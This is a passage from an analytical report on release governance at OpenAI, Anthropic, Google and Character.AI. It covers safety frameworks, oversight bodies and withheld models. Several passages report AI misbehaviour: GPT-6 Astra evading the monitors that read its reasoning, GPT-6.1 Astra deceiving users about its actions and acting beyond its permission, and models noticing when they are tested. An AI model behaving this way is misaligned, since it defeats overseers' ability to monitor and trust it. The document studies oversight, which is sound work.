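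However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra had become harder to monitor than Sol. Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in every setting.

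Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is debatable. The framework required it to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI halted some of the work, continued with smaller projects under tighter controls, and restarted the large run four days before it formally declared the model Critical. It could argue that it had specified the safeguards by then. But in 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and it released Astra with the update unfinished. The framework gives detailed examples of safeguards only for the High level, so outsiders had no published standard for checking whether the protections were adequate for Critical.

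*Path to Astra* also gives the conclusion as what "we believe", without saying what the SAG recommended or who approved the release. The system card is more informative about internal use. OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model had to pass before staff could use it, and its monitoring system alerted people who could stop a workload. These rights to block and to reverse are stronger than any that Appendix B gives the SAG, but they apply to internal use, where stopping a model affects staff rather than customers.

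### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. On 28 September the company cancelled the release because its researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, first reported the cancellation.

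The tests showed that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users the truth about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI has not published the scores, so outsiders can't tell how large either decline was.

Jain, who spoke for the decision, described a trade-off between a model that oversteps its authority and one that keeps stopping to ask permission, which can be lazy and give up when a task becomes difficult. Jain told CBS News (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*) that GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models but fell short on staying within its authority and reporting on its work. According to KBC, Jain said OpenAI also wants models to be developed safely inside the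 company, but sets an extremely high bar for models it ships to users.

Nobody has said publicly who made the decision. Under Appendix B it belonged to Altman or someone he had designated. Nobody has disclosed whether the SAG gave an opinion, whether that opinion was unanimous, or whether any executive wanted to launch. Possibly no executive had to choose. If a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, as OpenAI described in November, GPT-6.1 Astra may have failed the review and gone no further.

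It is also unclear whether the Preparedness Framework determined the outcome. Deception is not one of its tracked capabilities, and exceeding a user's permission usually causes far less than "severe harm". Both still matter under the framework when a model has dangerous hacking skills, because OpenAI may need to show that such a model follows instructions and seldom deceives people. That would have been harder to show for a successor to a Critical model that was more deceptive than its predecessor. But Jain's "bar" could equally be an ordinary standard of product quality, like the one OpenAI promised for model behaviour after the GPT-4o rollback.

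### What the decision cost

OpenAI has given no figure for what withholding GPT-6.1 Astra cost. It gave up an October launch and announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, where it had often presented new models. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* noted that OpenAI competes with Anthropic for the programmers who attend.

OpenAI's loss from withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was limited, however. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old and still on sale. On the day of the conference, OpenAI published safety information about "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. It also released two other models in the 6.1 series, Sol and Terra. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reported that the company would train GPT-6.1 Astra's base further and use it for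 later models in the GPT-6 series.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers had waited only weeks for a better flagship model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, and OpenAI cut the price of using it by 20%. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reported that OpenAI rated the model Critical in cybersecurity and that it was the company's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. For a High rating in self-improvement, the April 2025 rules require tighter security against theft but no further safeguards before release.

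### Real authority or a convenient agreement

The September decision can be read as a sign that safety staff had gained real authority. The company gave up an imminent launch because of faults its researchers found, even though the model was better at things customers pay for. Releases matter to OpenAI's revenue, which had reached about $40 billion a year by August, with much of the growth following the launch of GPT-5.6, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). Anthropic had already reached $47 billion in May. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra when it could have launched it with restrictions, as it had with GPT-6 Astra.

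The contrast with April 2025 supports this reading. Staff who felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update had only their impressions, while the user data was favourable. In 2026 the researchers had tests that showed a decline from one version to the next. That evidence alone could have given them more influence, even without a change in the written rules.

The other reading is that leadership had its own reasons to withhold the model. Altman had just endorsed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, and launching a less obedient model would have embarrassed him. Executives from OpenAI and other AI companies were due to meet President Trump the next day. A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had entered government websites, and it had halted some training of its top models. Florida was suing the company, and a spokesperson used the occasion to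 offer to work with "Florida and other states" on rules for the whole industry. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly in 2027, at a valuation of up to $1 trillion.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. A business that lets an agent handle its files wants to know what the agent did, so deception and unauthorised actions are product defects as well as safety problems. Withholding the model spared OpenAI complaints from customers, and the company could still sell GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

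These readings conflict less than they seem to. In Aghion and Tirole's model, real authority requires some agreement of interests, so finding that agreement at OpenAI does not prove that the researchers lacked real authority. They almost certainly had some, since executives would not have known about the two declines without the researchers' tests. There is much weaker evidence that they could have stopped a launch Altman wanted, because nothing public shows that he wanted this one.

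Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute told the BBC, in a report carried by KBC, that the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra was a welcome sign, but that independent regulators should also check developers' safety work. If the SAG reviewed the model, OpenAI's framework requires a record of the group's conclusion and reasoning. Publishing that record, with its date and the name of whoever made the final decision, would show whether the advice came before leadership had decided.

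## Anthropic: the Responsible Scaling Officer, the trust and the Mythos release

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has to share the decision to release a model with a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive who carries out the company's frontier safety framework. The RSO is formally a stronger check than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, because OpenAI's chief executive can reject the group's advice and launch a model the same day. But in October 2024 Anthropic gave the RSO post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, who owns shares now worth about $20 billion.

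### Who decides, and who hears about it afterwards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, organises the process around Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Anthropic's specialists assess the dangers of its models and draft a report. Colleagues then look for weaknesses in it, usually with some outside help. The report and the internal criticism go to Amodei and the RSO, who make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any release or development plans that follow from it.

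The RSO also approves decisions about particular models, checks large contracts against the policy, sees that safety work gets enough resources, receives reports of breaches, and rules on what the policy means. Because two people have to decide together, either can presumably block a release by withholding approval. However, Anthropic does not state in the policy what happens if they disagree, who appoints the RSO, or who can dismiss the RSO. If Amodei can dismiss the RSO, the RSO can block a release only as long as Amodei allows it.

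| Who | Power over a release | When they see the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and RSO | Decide jointly | Before the decision |
| Board of directors | Approves changes to the policy; has to approve a Risk Report in one special case | Normally after the decision |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Can demand an outside review and has to approve the reviewers; has to approve a Risk Report in the same special case | Normally after the decision, with regular briefings |
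| Outside reviewers | Publish criticism, but cannot stop anything | Within a week of the board and the trust |
| Staff | Can report breaches, anonymously if they wish | At least 200 people get the full report, others a lightly redacted one |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body that elects most of Anthropic's directors. Like the board, it normally receives a Risk Report once Amodei and the RSO have approved it. If Anthropic publishes a report on 1 February and releases a slightly better model on 1 March, the next report can come as late as 1 August. Directors and trustees might then receive the formal assessment of that model five months after customers started using it. If a model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, however, Anthropic has to publish an analysis at release.

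The special case concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk. The company might admit that a model is dangerous but argue that it adds little danger because competitors' models pose the same risks. If this argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. This gives the trust something close to a veto when a company under pressure would find it easiest to excuse itself. But Anthropic does not specify who judges how large a role the argument played. OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had a similar weakness, since it could not review a model that nobody sent to it.

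Anthropic's staff have better protection than OpenAI's had in 2023. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns, and staff can take complaints about the RSO to a member of the board. Until July, all staff with ordinary clearance were entitled to the unredacted Risk Reports. Anthropic now guarantees the reports to only 200 people, less than 4% of its roughly 5,300 employees, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information.

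### The officer is a founder

Kaplan took over as RSO from Sam McCandlish. The July policy does not name the current holder, but the two men Anthropic has publicly named to the post are both co-founders. According to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), Kaplan guides the company's long-term research agenda and oversees development of its basic models. As RSO he would therefore judge the safety of models he had helped to build.

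He would also gain a great deal from their success. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists 242,351,170 shares for Kaplan, including some options and stock awards, based on the amended prospectus that Anthropic had to file before selling shares to the public. They were worth about $20.1 billion at the offer price of $83, and $3.4 billion more when the shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading.

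Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reported that the founders have promised to give 80% of their equity to charity. That would leave Kaplan with about $4 billion at the offer price. The pledge greatly reduces what he could spend on himself, but a donor who cares about a cause still has a reason to want the shares to rise.

### What the trust can do

The trust is the part of Anthropic's structure meant to be free of this interest. It is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. It holds one special share, Class T, which pays nothing but lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* identifies the trust's chair as Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health.

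Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees, according to a passage quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Under the design in Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Shareholders therefore can't install a trustee who favors them, but it is also hard for anyone outside the trust to replace a trustee who is passive.

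The trust cannot dismiss Amodei. In 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson said the trust could not remove the chief executive "or any other employee", according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* draws the same conclusion from the prospectus. Trustees who lost confidence in him would have to persuade the directors they had elected to dismiss him, or replace them with directors who would. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Sam Altman themselves and still failed to keep him out, so a trust that has to work through directors is unlikely to find it easier to remove a chief executive.

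The trust's choice of directors still matters, because directors approve changes to the policy and can demand better information. Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. He has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he is used to waiting for a regulator's permission. He and Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House, make up the board's safety and risk committee. Neither man made his career in AI, so the committee probably depends on Anthropic's staff to explain the technical evidence. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it has formal authority over staff who know much more about AI than its members do.

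Because a single shareholder, the trust, elects most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq classifies Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules about independent directors. Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. She is a co-founder and Dario Amodei's sister.

### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's designers called it an experiment. They explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the worry that big investors could use this provision if the trust ever cost them money.

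The share structure in the 2026 prospectus shifts some of the threat from investors to the founders. The seven founders control Founder LLC, which holds the only Class F share. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Issuing more shares cannot dilute it. The founders decide by majority how to cast its votes, so any four of them can outvote all other shareholders combined, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* noted. Dario Amodei and his sister each have one of the seven votes. Large partners such as Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which normally have no vote.

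According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on special matters. How many votes these employees get depends almost entirely on how much of their stock they have pledged to charity. This gives the most influence to people who are giving away much of their fortune and who may care more about the mission than an ordinary investor would.

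At OpenAI in 2023, the staff defeated the directors by threatening to leave. In a comparable dispute, Anthropic's staff would have an official vote, though they would need the founders on their side. If the trust wanted to replace Amodei, it would have to consider the founders and staff from the start, which the four OpenAI directors failed to do. It might also decide not to try, because most employees own shares or hope to, and Amodei helped to found the company they chose to join.

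When most of the founders have gone, their special share disappears and the trust becomes the most powerful body in the company. Directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace them all at once. Until the special share disappears, the trust is most independent on questions where the founders don't strongly disagree with it.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026 and dropped its best-known promise, made in the first version in 2023, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the passage. The 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. That commitment was not absolute, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*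 from May 2025 allowed temporary measures if the company could not put the required safeguards in place at once, provided that they reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

The new policy commits Anthropic to delay only in certain circumstances, all of which involve a "highly capable" model. This means a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that helps double the pace of AI progress.

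| Situation when safeguards are inadequate | Before February 2026 | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| The model is highly capable, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Do not train or deploy | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| The model is highly capable, and strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Do not train or deploy | Delay until Anthropic's precautions match theirs |
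| The model is highly capable, and a competitor is close behind with weak precautions | Do not train or deploy | No promise to delay |
| The model could help to make biological weapons but is not highly capable | Do not train or deploy | A promise to maintain certain protections, but no promise to delay |

The standard of proof matters as much as the list. Anthropic has to delay if it has "clear evidence" that nobody is close behind, or "strong evidence" that everybody is being careful. AI companies keep their unreleased models secret, so Anthropic will seldom have either, and the policy leaves it free to continue when it is unsure. Under OpenAI's rule on competitors, by contrast, OpenAI has to confirm what a competitor has released before lowering its own safeguards, so it has to keep them in place when it is unsure.

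Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Kaplan told Time magazine that it had not made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The revision also introduced the Risk Reports, along with a rule that the board and the trust must approve heavy reliance on marginal risk.

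The old thresholds had also become hard to apply. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, the company concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic replaced the rule just as it was about to apply, which may look suspicious. But crossing the threshold would have required a written case about the model's risks, not necessarily a pause, and Anthropic published a report on those risks anyway.

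Critics objected more to the broken promise than to the argument. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its commitments, but argued that people had relied on them and that the reversal made trust between companies and governments harder. He added that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the changes inside the company, had not worked there when it made the commitments. The research organisation GovAI was more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but feared that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

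GovAI's point is persuasive if Anthropic would have broken the promise when it mattered. But the promise may have made that less likely, because an RSO who wanted to stop a release could show Amodei a sentence that required it. The revision left the RSO's formal authority intact but made it much harder to use. The RSO now usually has to persuade Amodei that stopping is wise, and he can answer that competitors won't stop.

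Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. The right to propose removing the old promise therefore belonged to the two people it constrained most directly. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Anthropic has not published how the directors voted or what the trustees advised.

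### Withholding Mythos

In April 2026, six weeks after giving up the promise to pause, Anthropic still chose to withhold a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Months later it released a version to everyone. It now offers the same underlying model in two forms. The public can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against hacking and biological misuse, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

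The policy did not require Anthropic to be this careful. Its list of dangerous capabilities covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but has no threshold for hacking. Anthropic's caution with Mythos Preview is evidence against the prediction that the company would never slow down once it was free not to. But when a company acts cautiously without a rule requiring it, outsiders have no rule to check its conduct against.

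Without a threshold, it is also harder to tell who had the right to decide. The RSO approves releases based on risk assessments, so if Anthropic treated the hacking tests as a risk assessment, the decision belonged to Amodei and the RSO together. If Amodei saw the decision as a question of which customers to serve, he could have settled it with the heads of product and security. The policy does not require Anthropic to say publicly which happened. The trust had little formal part in the decision. Anthropic did not give trustees the right to demand an outside review, or guarantee them regular briefings, until 29 April.

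The later public release required different evidence. A demonstration that the model can break into computers is enough reason to restrict it, but whether to release it to everyone depends on how well the safeguards prevent such use and how many flaws defenders have already repaired. Staff who test safeguards should therefore have had more influence over the second decision than the first. They would also have been under time pressure, since every month of delay gave competitors time to catch up.

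In June, Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of the US government's order on foreign nationals. The company's internal rules had no bearing on that order.

Restricting Mythos Preview cost Anthropic sales to the public, but it also had some commercial advantages. Limited access signals to large customers that a model is powerful, lets the company charge the ones that need it most, and saves computing power. As with OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, safety and business interests favored roughly the same decision, so the case can't show what Amodei and the RSO would do if the two conflicted.

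### What a delay would cost now

The prospectus gives an idea of how far apart they could be. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same period, but about $72 billion of this was an accounting charge that grew because Anthropic had become more valuable. Its adjusted operating profit was $1.6 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

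Its future bills are much larger. The Wall Street Journal, in the article carried by Hindustan Times, put Anthropic's commitments for computing power and data centres at about $900 billion. Anthropic owes $252 billion of that to Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported that the company also agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion by 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the computers are running. At that rate, the contract would take more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter, which was $5.6 billion.

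Under these contracts, Anthropic has to pay for most of its computers whether or not it has a new model to run on them, so postponing a release saves it less than it would save a company that rents computers by the day. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reported that two customers supply about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, so losing either of them to a competitor during a delay would hurt the company.

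However, Anthropic can afford to wait for a while. It had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and it raised more than $107 billion in November. Cyert and March called spare resources like these organisational slack, and their theory predicts few open disputes over releases while a company has this much of it. The release process would face a harder test if growth slowed while the payments continued.

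In the filing, Anthropic also warned investors that models may notice when the company is testing them, and that this significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. It added that new capabilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed", and that it might then have to withdraw the model at great expense. An RSO who approves a model based on tests it may have recognised is therefore acting under considerable uncertainty, and commercial pressure influences a judgement most when the evidence is unclear.

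Anthropic does not disclose what it spends on safety. It has said that safety work used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research during a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. That share is small, but some safety work needs expert attention more than computing power, and one week may not be typical.

### Two duties in one person

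At Tarn, the invented company with the health chatbot, Marek wanted to launch and Ines wanted to prevent accidents. At Anthropic, the same founders are responsible for both launching models and preventing accidents. Amodei runs the business and decides whether its models are safe enough. If Kaplan is still the RSO, he develops the models, approves them, and has a vote in Founder LLC.

One argument for this arrangement is that a separate safety officer needs colleagues' goodwill and may soften a report to keep it, as Dalton's specialists did. A founder with billions of dollars and a seventh of the controlling vote doesn't depend on anyone for promotion. A founder also knows the technology at first hand, so the chief executive can't easily dismiss an objection as a misunderstanding. And an RSO who shares the formal right to decide has less reason to hide early findings than the adviser in Aghion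 and Tirole's model.

The founders' history also supports the case. They left OpenAI because they disagreed with its approach to safety, and later restricted Mythos Preview when their own policy didn't require it. Their voting control protects them from shareholders who would punish a delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes a warning in the filing that the company may make decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests". A hired officer at an ordinary listed company could not give investors such a warning. If the founders do give equal weight to safety and growth, departments don't fight over the two at the top of the company, because the same people bear the consequences of both.

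The opposing argument is that the quarrel was useful. When Ines objects and Marek disagrees, someone above them has to hear both sides, and there is usually a record of what each said. If one founder privately weighs a launch against a danger, no record has to exist, and a director who asks will hear only the conclusion. Fama and Jensen would accept the same person proposing and approving a decision mainly in a simple organisation whose managers own most of it. Anthropic has thousands of specialised employees, and its founders together own about 10% of it, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

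Beliefs, as well as money, could bias them. The founders believe that the world is safer if careful companies have the best models. The filing describes capability and safety as "mutually reinforcing", and thezvi reads it as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its competitors unless its models learn to improve themselves. Someone who sincerely holds these beliefs can find a safety argument for almost any launch. Anthropic made this kind of argument in the February revision, when it justified dropping a precaution by the need to stay in a position to be careful. The argument may be correct, but outsiders have little reason to rely on it when the people who make it gain so much from the conclusion. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reported that Anthropic warned investors that the founders' interests may differ from those of other shareholders.

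The second case is stronger under the definitions, because a founder who judges models while owning billions of dollars in shares has a conflict of interest. The arrangement also leaves the conflict between positions in place among the other 5,300 employees, some of whom sell models while others test them. Dahrendorf would expect those without a say over releases to want one. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September, spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day the shares began trading and called for a ban on AI systems that improve themselves.

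The first case is stronger on the alternatives. An independent officer with no shares, no vote and little knowledge of the models might be unbiased but have no effect. Anthropic could keep the founders' expertise and still reduce the conflict of interest by requiring a third signature from someone the trust appoints and pays. Amodei seems to accept that good intentions are not enough, since he wrote in November that safety depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

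Anthropic may soon have to apply the new rules to a harder case than Mythos. As its shares went on sale, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). If that part is the threshold for automated research, the remaining promises to delay could take effect for the first time. Amodei and the RSO would then have to judge whether Anthropic had a clear lead over its competitors, and Anthropic might have to give up that lead if they decided it did.

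## Google and Character.AI: one chatbot technology in a large company and a start-up

By 2020 Google had built one of the most capable chatbots in existence, but for three years it would not let the public use it. Two of the researchers behind it, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left in late 2021 and released a similar product within a year through their own start-up, Character.AI. Google released a chatbot in March 2023, although two of its reviewers had recommended against it. Because some of the same people worked with much the same technology at two very different organisations, it is easier than usual to see how the organisations affected the release decisions.

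### The chatbot Google kept to itself

De Freitas started the project on the side while he was an engineer at YouTube. Google described the resulting chatbot, Meena, in a research paper in 2020. In Google's own test of conversational quality, Meena scored 79%, compared with 86% for humans and 56% for a prize-winning rival, according to MIT Technology Review. Google said it would not offer a public demonstration until it had vetted Meena for safety and bias.

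Meena's developers wanted at least a limited release, like the one OpenAI had given its early model GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, said Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. His account appears in *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal article on Fox Business. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had announced the principles in 2018, after employees protested against the company's military work. Staff also remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had goaded into supporting Hitler in 2016.

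Shazeer joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. He had helped to invent the transformer, the design behind most modern language models. He and De Freitas asked Google to give outside researchers access to LaMDA, to build it into the company's voice assistant, and later to let the public try it. The assistant had more than 500 million monthly users. Its team ran experiments with LaMDA, but executives would not approve a public demonstration. At Google's conference in May 2021, Pichai showed only two recorded conversations, in which LaMDA answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane.

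The stated reasons for the refusals were safety and fairness, but people familiar with the company told the Journal that executives also worried about Google's reputation and its search advertising. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in nearly $283 billion in 2022, most of it from advertising. Executives and reviewers wanted the same outcome for partly different reasons, so the refusals are weak evidence that reviewers could have stopped a launch the executives wanted.

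Critics inside Google did not have a secure position either. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, left in late 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of models like LaMDA. She said Google had fired her, which Google denied. At the time, Google was withholding its chatbot from the public while in dispute with the researchers who had explained in most detail why it might be dangerous.

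Pichai personally asked Shazeer and De Freitas to stay, but he would not promise to release LaMDA. They left because Google was too cautious for them, and Shazeer later said, "We'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup." Hirschman's "exit" is usually a remedy for people who think their organisation is behaving badly, and at an AI company one might expect the more cautious people to be the ones who leave.

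Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022 and again decided against it. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google fired that year after he claimed that LaMDA was sentient, said the company changed its mind because his conclusions had caused internal controversy. He has an obvious interest in that account. If he is right, the release was delayed by an embarrassing argument among staff rather than by a finding about LaMDA's possible effects on users.

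### Character.AI

Shazeer became chief executive of Character.AI and De Freitas its president. They incorporated the company in November 2021 and opened the service to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. Users could create chatbots and talk to ones made by others, including imitations of Socrates and of psychologists. As far as the public record shows, the founders themselves decided to launch. The company had no published safety framework and no known committee whose approval they needed.

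The founders took some precautions. The service filtered sexual content, which many users resented, and reminded people that the characters' statements were made up. But Character.AI was slow to hire senior safety staff. In October 2024 it announced that it had hired a head of trust and safety and a head of content policy within the previous six months. If nobody had held those posts before, the service had run for about a year and a half without either. In that time the company had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion, and by 2024 it had about 20 million users a month, many of them young.

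In August 2024 Google paid to license Character.AI's technology and rehired both founders, along with some of their research staff. The Wall Street Journal reported a price of about $2.7 billion. One of the founders, Noam Shazeer, became a technical leader of Gemini, Google's main family of models. Character.AI kept its users and the legal risk but lost the two people who had decided to launch. A Google researcher who disagreed with a refusal to launch could conclude from the deal that leaving, launching elsewhere and coming back can pay extremely well.

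The first major lawsuit came two months later. Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had killed himself that February. She alleged that he had become dependent on a Character.AI chatbot, that it had held sexual conversations with him, and that the founders had knowingly released a product dangerous to children. She also sued Google, accusing it of helping to create the technology. Google answered that the two companies were separate and that it had never designed or managed the product. Families in Texas, Colorado and New York brought similar cases. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, including claims against Google.

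Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024, and in October 2025 it announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. By then it had a hired chief executive, Karandeep Anand. This sequence fits Weber's theory, which predicts that rules will constrain decisions more once a manager replaces a founder. But the company was also facing several lawsuits and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, which could have led a founder to make the same decision.

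Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with the families on undisclosed terms. As a result, no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths and injuries, and the founders never had to explain at trial what they knew when they launched or whether anyone had advised them to wait. Much more is known about OpenAI's early releases because Elon Musk's lawsuit went to trial.

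### The review of Bard

ChatGPT's success changed what Google's leaders wanted. In December 2022 they declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" that would shorten the assessment of possible harms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told the research and safety executives on its Advanced Technology Review Council that Pichai was pushing hard for releases. Jen Gennai, who ran the Responsible Innovation group, attended the meeting and described it to her staff. In a recording of her remarks, she gave Walker's message as "This is the company priority" and added that some executives had said they would maintain safety standards. The recording is one of the sources for *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times article from April 2023 carried by Communications Today.

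Gennai's group was responsible for upholding the AI principles that had kept Meena from the public. Google scored products for release readiness in several categories, and in December Gennai told her staff that some of the thresholds might have to be lowered. Child safety would still need 100%, but for fairness, "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something". Bloomberg reported the remark in an article based on interviews with 18 current and former workers, which Insurance Journal carried as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

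Google then asked employees to try its new chatbot, Bard. One reported that Bard's advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another said its answers on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted a message calling Bard "worse than useless" and asking the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, but it had no formal role in the decision.

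In March two reviewers on Gennai's staff submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the release. According to the Times' sources, Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled the evaluation. A former employee later gave a similar account in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, but may have been one of the earlier sources.

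Gennai disputed these accounts. She told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms". She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, because she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. They had approved a limited launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

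Her replies do not refute the central allegation, that she deleted the reviewers' advice on whether to launch Bard. She saw the deletion as a correction because, in her view, giving such advice was not the reviewers' role. The disagreement is over whether her other edits made Bard look safer or more dangerous. Only a comparison of the two drafts could settle that, and neither is public.

By Gennai's account, her staff had little more than the power to be informed, one of the five powers that companies call "review". They could list risks but not recommend what to do about them. Gennai said she limited what they could say because Bard was labelled an "experiment", and employees told Bloomberg that leaders expected the public to forgive the faults of anything with that label. At OpenAI, Altman told Murati that a model was exempt from review, whereas Google's reviewers did examine Bard but lost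 the right to object because of how it was classified.

The leaders who approved Bard's launch may never have read that two specialists opposed it. But they almost certainly knew about doubts over Bard, since thousands of employees had seen one colleague's plea. They also held jobs in which people get credit for launching products. By Gennai's account, she was the only person responsible for safety who took part in referring the decision to senior leaders, and nobody in the group that decided was responsible for safety.

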